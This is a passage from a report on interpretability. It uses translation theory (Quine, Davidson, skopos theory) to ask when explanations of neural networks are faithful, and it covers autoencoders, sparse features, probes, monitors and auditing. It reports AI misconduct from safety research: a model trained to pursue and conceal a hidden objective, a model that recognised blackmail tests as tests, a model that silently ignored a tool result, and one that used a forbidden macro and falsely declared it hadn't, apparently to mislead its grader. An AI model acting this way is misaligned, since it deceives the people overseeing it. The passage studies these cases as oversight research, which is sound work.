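The researcher who worked with Qwen 3.6-27B took a more direct approach by adding a fact check to the reward. A program lists the names and numbers in an explanation and looks for each in the original text. An explanation that mentions Jake and the number 17 scores 0.5 if only Jake is in the text. Over 800 training steps, the average fact-check score rose from 0.12 to 0.42, while the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. Language models that compared the explanations chose the new ones 84 per cent of the time.

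This is encouraging, because it suggests that a verbalizer can be more truthful without reconstructing less accurately. It also confirms that the FVE alone can't distinguish a fairly truthful verbalizer from a much less truthful one. But the check counts only exact matches, so a verbalizer can score well by naming Jake correctly even if it misdescribes everything he did. It also works only for claims about the text, since no program can look up whether the network was planning a rhyme.

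### What a good reconstruction establishes

Overseers most want to check claims about the network itself. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. It never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the NLA's explanations described the scenario as constructed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't compare this with what the model actually believed, so they made test prompts more realistic and found that the NLA tended to mention testing less often. It also mentioned testing less on ordinary conversations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the results would be the same if the activation recorded only that a prompt looked artificial, with no belief about being tested.

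A high FVE would not help decide between these readings. It shows that the explanation, together with what the reconstructor has learned, contains enough information to rebuild most of the activation. This rules out explanations that have nothing to do with the activation, and those that describe only the general topic when the activation depends on much more. But a high score doesn't show that any particular sentence is true, that the verbalizer got a true sentence from the activation, or that the network uses the information the sentence describes.

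A low score is also ambiguous, because the explanation may be poor, it may be accurate but omit something that is hard to put into words, or the reconstructor may work poorly. Zhang and Turner's warm start is an extreme case of the last problem. A reconstructor trained only on false summaries would probably do badly with true ones, just as a back-translator who had learned German from a faulty dictionary would make a sound translation look wrong.

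Brislin's own conclusion suggests a better check, which is to study how people respond to the original and translated versions. Researchers could use this to demonstrate that a translation was equivalent. In one test, bilingual people answer half of the questions in each language, and any question that gets different answers in the two languages needs to be reviewed. For an explanation of a network, the closest equivalent is to derive a prediction from a particular claim and test it on the network, as the researchers did with the mouse. NLAs have a mixed record on such tests. The edited rhyme worked about half the time, and the NLA didn't help in Karvonen and colleagues' prediction test.

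## Can two different explanations both be faithful?

The tests described so far judge one explanation at a time, so researchers who stop once an explanation passes don't learn whether a different one would have passed too. W. V. O. Quine raised the same problem about translation in *Word and Object* (1960).

### The rabbit and its parts

In Quine's "gavagai" example, a linguist hears a speaker say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She writes down "rabbit" and checks her guess by asking "Gavagai?" whenever an animal appears. The speaker says yes to rabbits of any colour and no to owls. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine allows her no evidence beyond such answers, because he thought people's observable behaviour could reveal everything there is to meaning.

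A colleague thinks the word means "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear still attached to the rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, so every answer that supports her translation also supports his.

She might point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The ear and foot belong to one rabbit but are two different parts. But to ask the question, she must already have translated "is the same as", and her colleague can translate that expression as "belongs with", so a yes from the speaker fits his dictionary too. Quine thought a translator could keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting the translations of others. He concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything speakers would ever say and still contradict each other.

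Quine thought there is no fact about which manual is right. As *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* puts it, "there isn't anything there to be found". In his view the physical facts settle every fact there is, and the relevant ones here, facts about behaviour, fit both manuals.

### What Davidson added

Quine's student Donald Davidson wanted an interpreter to work out when each sentence of a language would be true. For German, one result should be that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. But grass is green, so it is equally correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Why not translate the sentence as "Grass is green"?

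Davidson's reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson*, is that words recur in other sentences, so if "Schnee" meant grass, Germans who point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee" would be wrong. He also argues that a good theory must hold in circumstances that have not arisen. If snow were black, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green.

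This rules out the grass but not the rabbit parts, since every possible rabbit has parts. Davidson told interpreters to assume that speakers are mostly rational and right, which he called the principle of charity. Rawling explains that this still leaves many acceptable interpretations. Davidson accepted the remaining indeterminacy without alarm, and compared choosing among interpretations to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The philosopher Jackman thinks Davidson overestimated how much indeterminacy his method leaves.

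A text can have several good translations. Albert Camus's *L'Étranger* begins "Aujourd'hui, maman est morte", which Stuart Gilbert translated as "Mother died today" and Matthew Ward as "Maman died today". The narrator sounds more distant in Gilbert's version, and critics can defend either, but "Father died today" would be a mistranslation. When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, we need to know whether they differ as Gilbert's and Ward's translations do, or whether some of them are wrong about what the network computes.

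### 45,702 explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They compare their results to rival theories in science, while the comparison with Quine is this report's own.

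In a network with six hidden neurons, they ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm, and every match had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Together, the two methods produced 45,702 explanations of the same network.

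Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four functions. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

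Méloux and colleagues regard most of these explanations as incompatible because they describe different routes from input to output. That seems too strict for some of the circuits. Two circuits may each be able to compute XOR alone, just as GPT-2 Small has backup heads that can take over from its name movers. A complete explanation would then mention both circuits.

Other explanations do contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues list every reading of one circuit in another XOR network, and two of them differ only at the last step. In both, neuron $P$ is on when the two inputs are equal, and neuron $Q$ is on unless both inputs are 1. In one reading, the output is the opposite of $P$, while in the other, it is 1 when $P$ is off and $Q$ is on.

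| Inputs | $P$ | $Q$ | Opposite of $P$ | $P$ off and $Q$ on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The readings agree on every input because no input turns both neurons off. But a researcher can turn both off by running the network on (1, 1) and swapping in the value of $P$ from a run on (0, 1). One reading then predicts an output of 1 and the other predicts 0, so at least one prediction will be wrong. These readings are more like snow and grass than like rabbits and rabbit parts, because their predictions differ in a situation that doesn't normally arise.

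### Any algorithm for any network

Causal abstraction already tests explanations with swaps like this one, but it also needs a map that specifies which activations stand for which values of the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that philosophers faced a similar difficulty in saying what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only some mapping between the system's states and the computation's. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, and Hilary Putnam argued that even a rock would meet this requirement.

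*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for networks. With no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that every possible output can be reached from every layer.

The proof builds the map as a lookup table. In the earlier example, a network adds three numbers, and the claim is that it first computes $S = a+b$. Each input produces a different activation, so the table can match the activation for (1, 2, 3) to $S = 3$. This works whether or not the network ever computes $a+b$.

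Making the codebook work for swaps takes more ingenuity. Setting $S$ to 9 during a run on (1, 2, 3) should make the output 12. The codebook's author finds an unused activation from which the rest of the network outputs 12, and declares that it means "$S$ is 9 and everything else is as in (1, 2, 3)". The swap then succeeds by definition. The author never runs out of activations, because they are lists of real numbers and infinitely many of them produce each output, more than there are swaps to encode. Quine's second linguist similarly adjusted "is the same as" to protect the translation "rabbit part".

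Nobody could write down such a codebook for a real network, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find maps with the same effect. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and the name task from the Mary and John example. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained Pythia models on 100 per cent of swaps. These models had random weights and could not do the task, so the ability to solve it must have come largely from the map.

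They got a similar result on the task about pairs of shapes, using lists of numbers in place of shapes. The algorithm matched an untrained network on more than 80 per cent of swaps, where chance would give 50 per cent. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a network unless we also know how flexible the map was.

### Different features from the same data

The same problem arises in practice with SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of a small Pythia model, using the same text in the same order. Only the random seed, which determines the SAE's starting weights, differed. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

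The SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their roughly 32,000 features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. The proportion of shared features was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. The SAE's design also mattered, since earlier researchers had found that smaller SAEs of an older type shared more than 90 per cent of their features.

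Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a detection test. Its closest partner in the other SAE was active on single characters inside longer words. So an overseer who searches one SAE for a "deception" feature and finds none has learned little, because an SAE trained from another seed might have one.

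Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that the features that recur across seeds contribute most to reconstructing activations and preserving the network's predictions, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare details of wording. The unstable features also tend to lie in the same regions of activation space from one run to the next, even though the individual vectors differ. Two surveyors could likewise use different axes to locate the same hut, one placing it 3 km north and 1 km east of a village and the other 2.8 km north-east and 1.4 km north-west. To the extent that SAEs differ in this way, they describe the same region in different coordinates, and researchers should make claims about the region rather than about any one feature in it.

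### Can researchers narrow the choice?

In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the usual restriction to linear maps removed the most absurd results. As the largest Pythia model learned the name task, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, whereas the most complex map had fitted from the start. But a linear map could miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Simple maps also don't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues still found thousands of explanations with maps that only sorted activations into those that stand for 0 and those that stand for 1.

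Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity, one measure of simplicity, did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. Simplicity is more useful against codebooks, since a map with a separate entry for every swap has an impractically long description. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra length a given gain in accuracy is worth. Length also depends on vocabulary. In a language with a short word for undetached rabbit parts and none for rabbits, the second linguist's dictionary would be the shorter one.

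More interventions can settle cases like $P$ and $Q$, but not if researchers may keep adjusting the map, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers all the swaps that such tests use. Researchers have to fix the map first and then test it on something new. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored low. This is close to Davidson's point that a theory must hold in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Those circumstances must differ enough from the training examples, though, since the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names.

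Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each one helps people predict or control the network. They mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently. Physicists can use whichever is more convenient because they have a proof that both make identical predictions. Passing the same few hundred tests doesn't prove that two explanations of a network will always agree.

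### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva note that one network can have many explanations and one explanation can fit many networks. They propose that two explanations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them. By that standard, Quine's two manuals would be equivalent, since any speaker who fits one also fits the other.

Researchers can test whether two networks share an explanation without writing the explanation down. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter to the task, which should leave its explanation unchanged. Then they check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Activations are similar if a linear map can convert one set into the other. If the two networks work in the same way, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half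 the time. If the two networks work differently, the variant should nearly always be closer.

They repeat this $n$ times in each direction and count the number of times, $s$, that the variant is at least as close. Their score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

One hundred repetitions give 200 comparisons. The score is 1 if the variant wins 100 of them and 0 if it wins all 200.

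Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and turned each program into 100 transformers. Four programs sort the list and two count. Transformers built from the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between transformers built from different sorting programs, and 0.01 between those built from sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how different two methods are.

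On the name task, similarity scores averaged 0.73 among Pythia models and 0.92 among GPT-2 models, but only 0.13 between the two families. Earlier studies also found that the families use different circuits. If the result is right, there is good reason to apply an explanation of how a Pythia model with 160 million weights does this task to one with 2.8 billion.

The researchers also compared how GPT-2 predicts text with how it identifies parts of speech. The two had more in common when GPT-2 was predicting closing brackets or sentence-ending punctuation than they did across its predictions in general. A simple task may therefore be useful for studying part of a much harder one.

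The method doesn't entirely avoid the problem of rival circuits, because researchers need to know which parts of a network don't matter before they can make variants. For the name task, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits. The method also can't determine which of two rival explanations of a single network is correct. It can establish that two networks work the same way, which is very useful to someone who already has a good explanation of one of them.

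### Disagreements that matter to an overseer

An overseer can ignore many of these disagreements. If two explanations predict the same behaviour on every input and after every change to the network, the overseer can use whichever is easier to read. The two readings of the XOR circuit predict the same behaviour on every input, so the choice between them matters only to someone who plans to alter the network. An engineer who believes the output depends only on $P$ might delete $Q$ to save space. If the other reading is right, the smaller network will always answer 0.

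Disagreements between explanations matter most when they concern inputs nobody has tried. For example, GPT-2 Small might choose "Mary" in the sentence about the store because that name has occurred only once, or because it differs from the last name mentioned. Both explanations fit the ordinary prompts. They disagree if Mary is mentioned again before John gives the drink, because then neither name has occurred only once, but "Mary" still differs from the last name. When Wang and colleagues added such a sentence, the model made far more errors than when the added sentence repeated "John". This is strong evidence against the idea that the model only avoids the last name.

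If two explanations have both passed earlier tests, researchers should look for an input on which the explanations predict different outputs, then run the network on it. This is far more informative than testing many more prompts on which both predict the same output. Both explanations must be specific enough to make predictions, and a list of labelled features often isn't.

An input that would distinguish two explanations is sometimes hard to create. Claude Opus 4.6 may have declined to blackmail the engineer in Anthropic's scenario because it recognised a test, or it might have refused in any case. Both explanations fit every run of an obviously artificial scenario, but only the second implies that the model would refuse to blackmail a real engineer. To tell them apart, an overseer would need a test that the model doesn't recognise as one.

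## Does the purpose decide what must be preserved?

An engineer who wants to shrink a network and a regulator who has to approve it may need different things from the same explanation. The German linguist Hans Vermeer addressed a similar problem in translation in 1978, when he proposed that a translation's purpose, which he called its skopos after the Greek word for "aim", should determine how the translator works. He developed the idea with Katharina Reiß in a 1984 book.

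### The purpose comes first

Reiß and Vermeer conclude that there is no such thing as "the" translation of a text. One of their examples is a printed German obituary. If British readers want to know what German obituaries are like, the translator should follow the elaborate wording closely. If they only need to know that somebody has died, the translator should write the usual British kind of obituary. The first chapter of Genesis can also be translated in several ways. A translation meant as a magical text should keep the sound of the original words, even at the expense of their meaning, while one meant to inform should keep the meaning.

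They also rank the standards a translation must meet. It must serve its purpose, make sense to its readers in their situation, and be coherent with the source, which they call fidelity. Purpose overrides the other two, and making sense overrides fidelity. They reject equivalent effect as a general requirement because no adult today enjoys the *Iliad* as a kind of soap opera, as they think Homer's contemporaries did.

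The purpose also determines whether to preserve mistakes in the source. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus hardens the point of a wooden club in a fire that would really have scorched it. Translators who present the poem as a work of art keep this mistake, but someone translating a manual would probably correct a misprint. An explanation of a network clearly should preserve the network's mistakes, because they are often what the overseer is looking for.

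A translator can only follow these rules if the client states the purpose, the readers and the conditions of the job in a commission. Clients who don't do this have to "take what they get", according to a study of medicine leaflets quoted by the translation scholar Christiane Nord in *Skopos Theory and Functionalism in the New Millennium* (2018). They often get a text that would fit many purposes but doesn't meet all its readers' needs. Researchers who publish thousands of labelled features without knowing who will use them are in much the same position as a translator without a commission.

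Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, measured how stating the purpose affects machine translation. They had ChatGPT translate statements of corporate philosophy from the reports of 33 Japanese companies into English twice, once with a minimal prompt and once with a prompt that explained the purpose (appealing to investors around the world), the readers and the tone. ChatGPT also revised Google Translate's version using the same information. Two professionals then counted errors, with style errors weighted about twice as heavily as accuracy errors.

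| Translation | Error score, evaluator 1 | Error score, evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 1.82 | 2.29 |
| ChatGPT, minimal prompt | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| ChatGPT, purpose stated | 0.70 | 1.29 |
| ChatGPT revising Google, purpose stated | 0.38 | 1.03 |

The companies' official translations did worst. Kayano and Sugawara emphasise that ChatGPT beat them, but this is little evidence for the value of stating a purpose, since the official versions had faults of grammar and idiom that no commission would have prevented. The fairest comparison is between ChatGPT's two direct translations. One evaluator found about a third fewer errors when the prompt stated the purpose, and the other found no improvement. Eighteen English-speaking readers ranked the translations and preferred the version with a stated purpose, though the effect was small.

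Those readers ranked the translations by appeal and never saw the Japanese. The study therefore gives some evidence that stating a purpose makes a translation more appealing, but not that it makes the translation more accurate. Google's literal version scored highest on an automatic measure that rewards closeness to the source. Appeal may be all a client wants from a company brochure. But a developer could also commission an explanation of a network to reassure a regulator, and an explanation could do that without being accurate.

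### Loyalty

Critics of skopos theory have long worried about commissions like that. Reiß and Vermeer say that in translation the end justifies the means, and add only that the purposes must be justifiable. Anthony Pym complained that the theory produces "mercenary experts" who will fight for any purpose if paid. *Skopos theory*, a retrospective assessment, examines whether the theory describes what translators do or prescribes what they should do, which matters here because a dishonest translation also has a purpose.

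In *Function plus Loyalty*, Nord (2007) still puts purpose first but limits which purposes a translator may accept. She defines loyalty as a relationship between people, unlike fidelity, which is a relationship between two texts. Translators owe loyalty to the author, the client and the readers, none of whom expects to be betrayed. It may require translators to reveal their purpose and justify their decisions.

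Nord and her husband, the New Testament scholar Klaus Berger, published a German New Testament in 1999. Older versions call Jesus "Lord of the Sabbath", but theirs says he has the right to interpret the Sabbath in people's favour, because they took the Greek phrase to mean authority to interpret a rule. A reviewer objected that translators should serve the word, not master it. Nord replies to such critics that the preface explained the translation's aims and methods in detail. She and Berger usually chose one reading of an ambiguous passage, since ordinary readers can't weigh the scholarship themselves, but she holds that translators who do this must disclose and justify the choice. According to Houston (2023), many Bible translators still fear skopos theory even with loyalty added.

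A network has no author, so Nord's loyalty to the author does not apply, but loyalty to the reader still does. A regulator expects an explanation to be about the network, and a developer who picks the most reassuring of several explanations without saying so betrays that trust, even if each explanation passed some test.

Fidelity also can't come last for explanations of networks, although Reiß and Vermeer put it last for translations. A translated brochure can attract investors even if it strays from the Japanese original. But overseers nearly always want to do something about the network itself, and an explanation that misdescribes the relevant part usually won't help them do it. The purpose therefore determines which part of the computation an explanation has to get right, and how precisely.

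### Documents and instruments

In *A functional typology of translations*, Nord (2018) distinguishes two kinds of translation. A documentary translation gives readers information about the source text, as in a word-for-word gloss or an edition of Homer with footnotes. An instrumental translation serves a purpose of its own for new readers, like a "No entry" sign or a children's *Gulliver's Travels* that drops the satire and keeps the adventure. The Brazilian translator Mauricio Mendonça Cardozo translated Theodor Storm's German novella *Der Schimmelreiter* both ways. His documentary version keeps the North German setting, while his instrumental version moves the story to the Brazilian backlands.

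An account of how GPT-2 Small chooses "Mary" is documentary. An alarm that goes off when certain activations are high is more like an instrumental translation, because its users need it to work but don't have to learn anything about the network. The parallel is loose, since an alarm isn't a text. Problems arise when people treat something instrumental as documentary. A child who knows only the adapted *Gulliver* may think that Swift wrote a simple adventure story. Similarly, an overseer whose "deception" alarm works well may conclude that the network has a concept of deception, when the alarm may be responding to something that tends to accompany deception.

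### Finding the cause of a fault

In pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored its tools' results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

An NLA's explanations of the model's activations suggested that the model had computed the answer before it called the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's output.

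An engineer who wants to repair this fault needs an explanation that preserves the steps from cause to fault accurately enough to predict which change would remove it. The explanation can leave out how the model does arithmetic and how it composes the sentence around the number.

An overseer who wants to know whether the model meant to deceive the user needs to know when the NLA's explanations mention deception. In this case, they mentioned it only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to hide it. An engineer's report could omit this timing.

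### Looking for a hidden objective

When overseers suspect that a model has a hidden objective, they don't yet know what to look for. An explanation should above all preserve the connection between the model's odd behaviours and the motive behind them. It can get many names and details wrong as long as someone checks its leads, because a false lead then only wastes time.

Marks and colleagues (2025) devised a test for such investigations in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing a fictional study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including a harmless liking for recipes with chocolate and a harmful dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences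 and to conceal that it was doing so. The resulting model did whatever it believed reward models liked, including things that training had never rewarded.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three of them discovered its objective using SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data.

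Later researchers gave the task to AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The SAE may therefore have mainly been a complicated way to search the training data. This would be little help to an overseer if no single set of documents had caused the objective.

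Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA on ordinary text only. Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. The agent questioned the model, used whatever tools it had and wrote a report. It won if the report established that the model knew its odd preferences were documented faults of reward models.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE revealed features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connected them. The NLA sometimes described a behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the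 agents found, so it helped mainly by connecting those behaviours to a motive.

A tool that fails at least 85 per cent of the time can still be worth using if its successes are easy to confirm. But the conditions here were favourable, because the researchers applied both tools just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer often contained references to individual preferences but none to reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

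The NLA was also unnecessary when the agents could easily find the invented documents. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to come from.

### Monitoring a system in use

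A monitor has to preserve the difference between cases that need attention and cases that don't, even on inputs unlike those its designers tried. It can drop nearly everything else, including any description in words. It also has to use little compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

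The usual alternative is a probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation as input. A typical probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the activation and $p$ is the estimated probability that, say, a request is harmful. Researchers learn the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets to test whether SAE features, each of which is supposed to stand for one concept, work better in a monitor than plain activations. They expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, such as when labelled examples were scarce or often wrong, or when the test cases differed from the training cases. Probes that used SAE features won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

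Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in the same year. Their ordinary probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on kinds of data they weren't trained on. Probes limited to a small number of SAE features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar data, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards.

Skopos theory suggests why. A probe has a commission, because its labelled examples specify the distinction it must preserve. An SAE learns its features by reconstructing activations from all sorts of text, before anyone has specified what the features are for. But a probe can only detect something that researchers already know how to label. In the auditing game, researchers would have had to guess the answer before they could train a probe for reward-model bias. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe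 detects.

Even a good monitor can be hard to use when the danger is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations a day are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others classifies about 99 per cent of conversations correctly, yet it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. An overseer who can review only a few hundred conversations a day needs a monitor that preserves the distinction between dangerous and safe conversations much more sharply, and needs this more than a better explanation of why the monitor works.

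### Certifying that a property is absent

Researchers have to explain more of a network to prove that it lacks a particular circuit than to prove that it has one. If they find a circuit that steers answers towards whatever reward models score highly, and confirm its effect by intervention, they have shown that the circuit is there, even if they can't explain the other nine-tenths of the network. To prove that the network contains no such circuit, they have to account for every part that could contain one. They may leave a part out only if they can show that it couldn't produce this steering on any input that the proof covers.

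An unsuccessful search is still evidence of absence, but it may be very weak. Let $q$ be the probability, before the search, that a model has a hidden objective, and let $d$ be the probability that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after finding nothing the probability is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}.$$

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a certain motive, and uses a method that finds the motive 15 per cent of the time when it is present. After a failed search, the overseer should still put the probability at 46 per cent. Ten failed searches would lower it to 16 per cent if they were independent, but searches with the same tool aren't independent. An NLA that reads a layer where the motive doesn't appear will probably miss it every time.

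An explanation may also omit something that is certainly there. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's explanations of the tokens right beside these statements omitted the suspicion. They also worry that an NLA may be unable to put some information into words. For instance, a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to describe the backdoor's trigger.

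Overseers can simplify the task by asking for a narrower certificate. For example, Gross and colleagues' proofs about networks that pick the largest of four numbers cover every possible input. This was possible because the inputs are limited and everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer. Certifying that a language model never deceives would require a definition of deception precise enough to use in a proof, which nobody has.

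### The pragmatic and the ambitious

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing explanations complete enough to certify that something is absent from a network. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of real models, looks for the simplest method that helps, and measures progress by results. It accepts that it may understand only part of what the network does.

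The best argument for this approach is that researchers who use it can find out when they are wrong. A team that aims for general understanding can spend years collecting features that look meaningful, and the comparisons with probes suggest that this has happened. Companies also keep releasing new models, which someone has to judge with the methods available.

Leo Gao, first author on the GPT-4 SAE work, defends the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He is making a long-term bet that deeper understanding will carry over when models change. A probe that works on one model may fail on its successor, and nobody may notice until something goes wrong. Someone who knows the mechanism may be able to predict where it will fail. For example, the pizza method of modular addition has trouble when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other.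 Researchers who take the ambitious approach can also find out when they are wrong, by ablating everything outside a circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient, and then ablating the circuit to test whether it is necessary.

Much of this dispute is about which purpose matters most. Partial understanding is often enough to find a fault, uncover a hidden objective or monitor a system, but not to certify that a large network lacks some property. Nanda himself has argued that interpretability will not reliably detect deceptive AI. Gao's aim is better suited to certification, but so far the most complete circuits come from small, inefficient models trained to be sparse.

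A regulator who must decide about a model this year will therefore have to rely on pragmatic methods. If a search finds nothing, a loyal auditor would also report what they searched for, which parts of the network they covered, and how often the search finds objectives that researchers have planted.

### True findings from false explanations

If an explanation's purpose decides what it must preserve, an unfaithful explanation that leads to a true finding seems good enough. This may have happened in the auditing game. The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so when it mentioned known reward-model biases, they may have come from its own training instead of the activation. The auditor could use the lead either way, since both models had learned about the biases in the same training. But someone who wanted to know whether the model was representing the study while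 it wrote a recipe would need to know whether the biases came from the activation.

An unfaithful explanation is acceptable if it leads to a finding supported by evidence that doesn't depend on the explanation. Police can use an anonymous tip in the same way. They may not know how the caller found out, and the caller may be wrong about most of the story, but if they dig where the caller suggested and find a body, the body is evidence regardless of the tip.

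Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely followed this rule with the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have been the cause, but the model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then found the half-translated training examples. To confirm that these caused the fault, researchers could retrain the model without them and see whether it still switched languages.

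A check is only useful if it could have shown that the finding was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report strong agreement between NLA explanations and SAE features, but note that the explanations are often more specific than the features. A feature for animals is consistent with both an explanation about a rabbit and one about a mouse, so it couldn't show that the explanation named the wrong animal.

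Researchers also need to count the leads that failed. A tool that makes enough suggestions will eventually make a true one, so a few successful cases can't show whether it does better than guessing. The win rate of 12 to 15 per cent is informative because agents without the NLA won less than 3 per cent of the time.

Some findings can't be confirmed by evidence outside the model. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (small stored programs). It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. Anyone can confirm this by reading the script. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that, according to the NLA, the model added the line to mislead the grader. The script isn't enough to confirm that motive, because the model might have written the line before deciding to use a macro and then failed to correct it. The claim about motive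 depends on the explanation being faithful, so researchers would have to test it on the model, for instance by removing every sign that the work will be graded and seeing whether the false line disappears.

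## Which duties of professional interpreters carry over?

A judge who speaks no Spanish may have to decide whether to believe a witness who speaks only Spanish. She can't check the interpreter's English against the original, so courts regulate how interpreters behave. A neural network's overseers depend on its explainers in a similar way, especially for claims about the model's motives, which evidence from outside the model often can't confirm.

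Many American courts base their interpreter rules on the *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, a template written in consultation with judges, lawyers, court administrators and interpreters. The code was not written for neural networks, so the duties for explainers proposed below are this report's own.

### What a court interpreter must do

The code's first rule forbids interpreters to alter, omit or add anything, or to explain what they interpret. The rule is meant to make the English record reflect precisely what the witness said, and to let people who don't speak English follow the proceedings as well as English speakers of the same education and intelligence.

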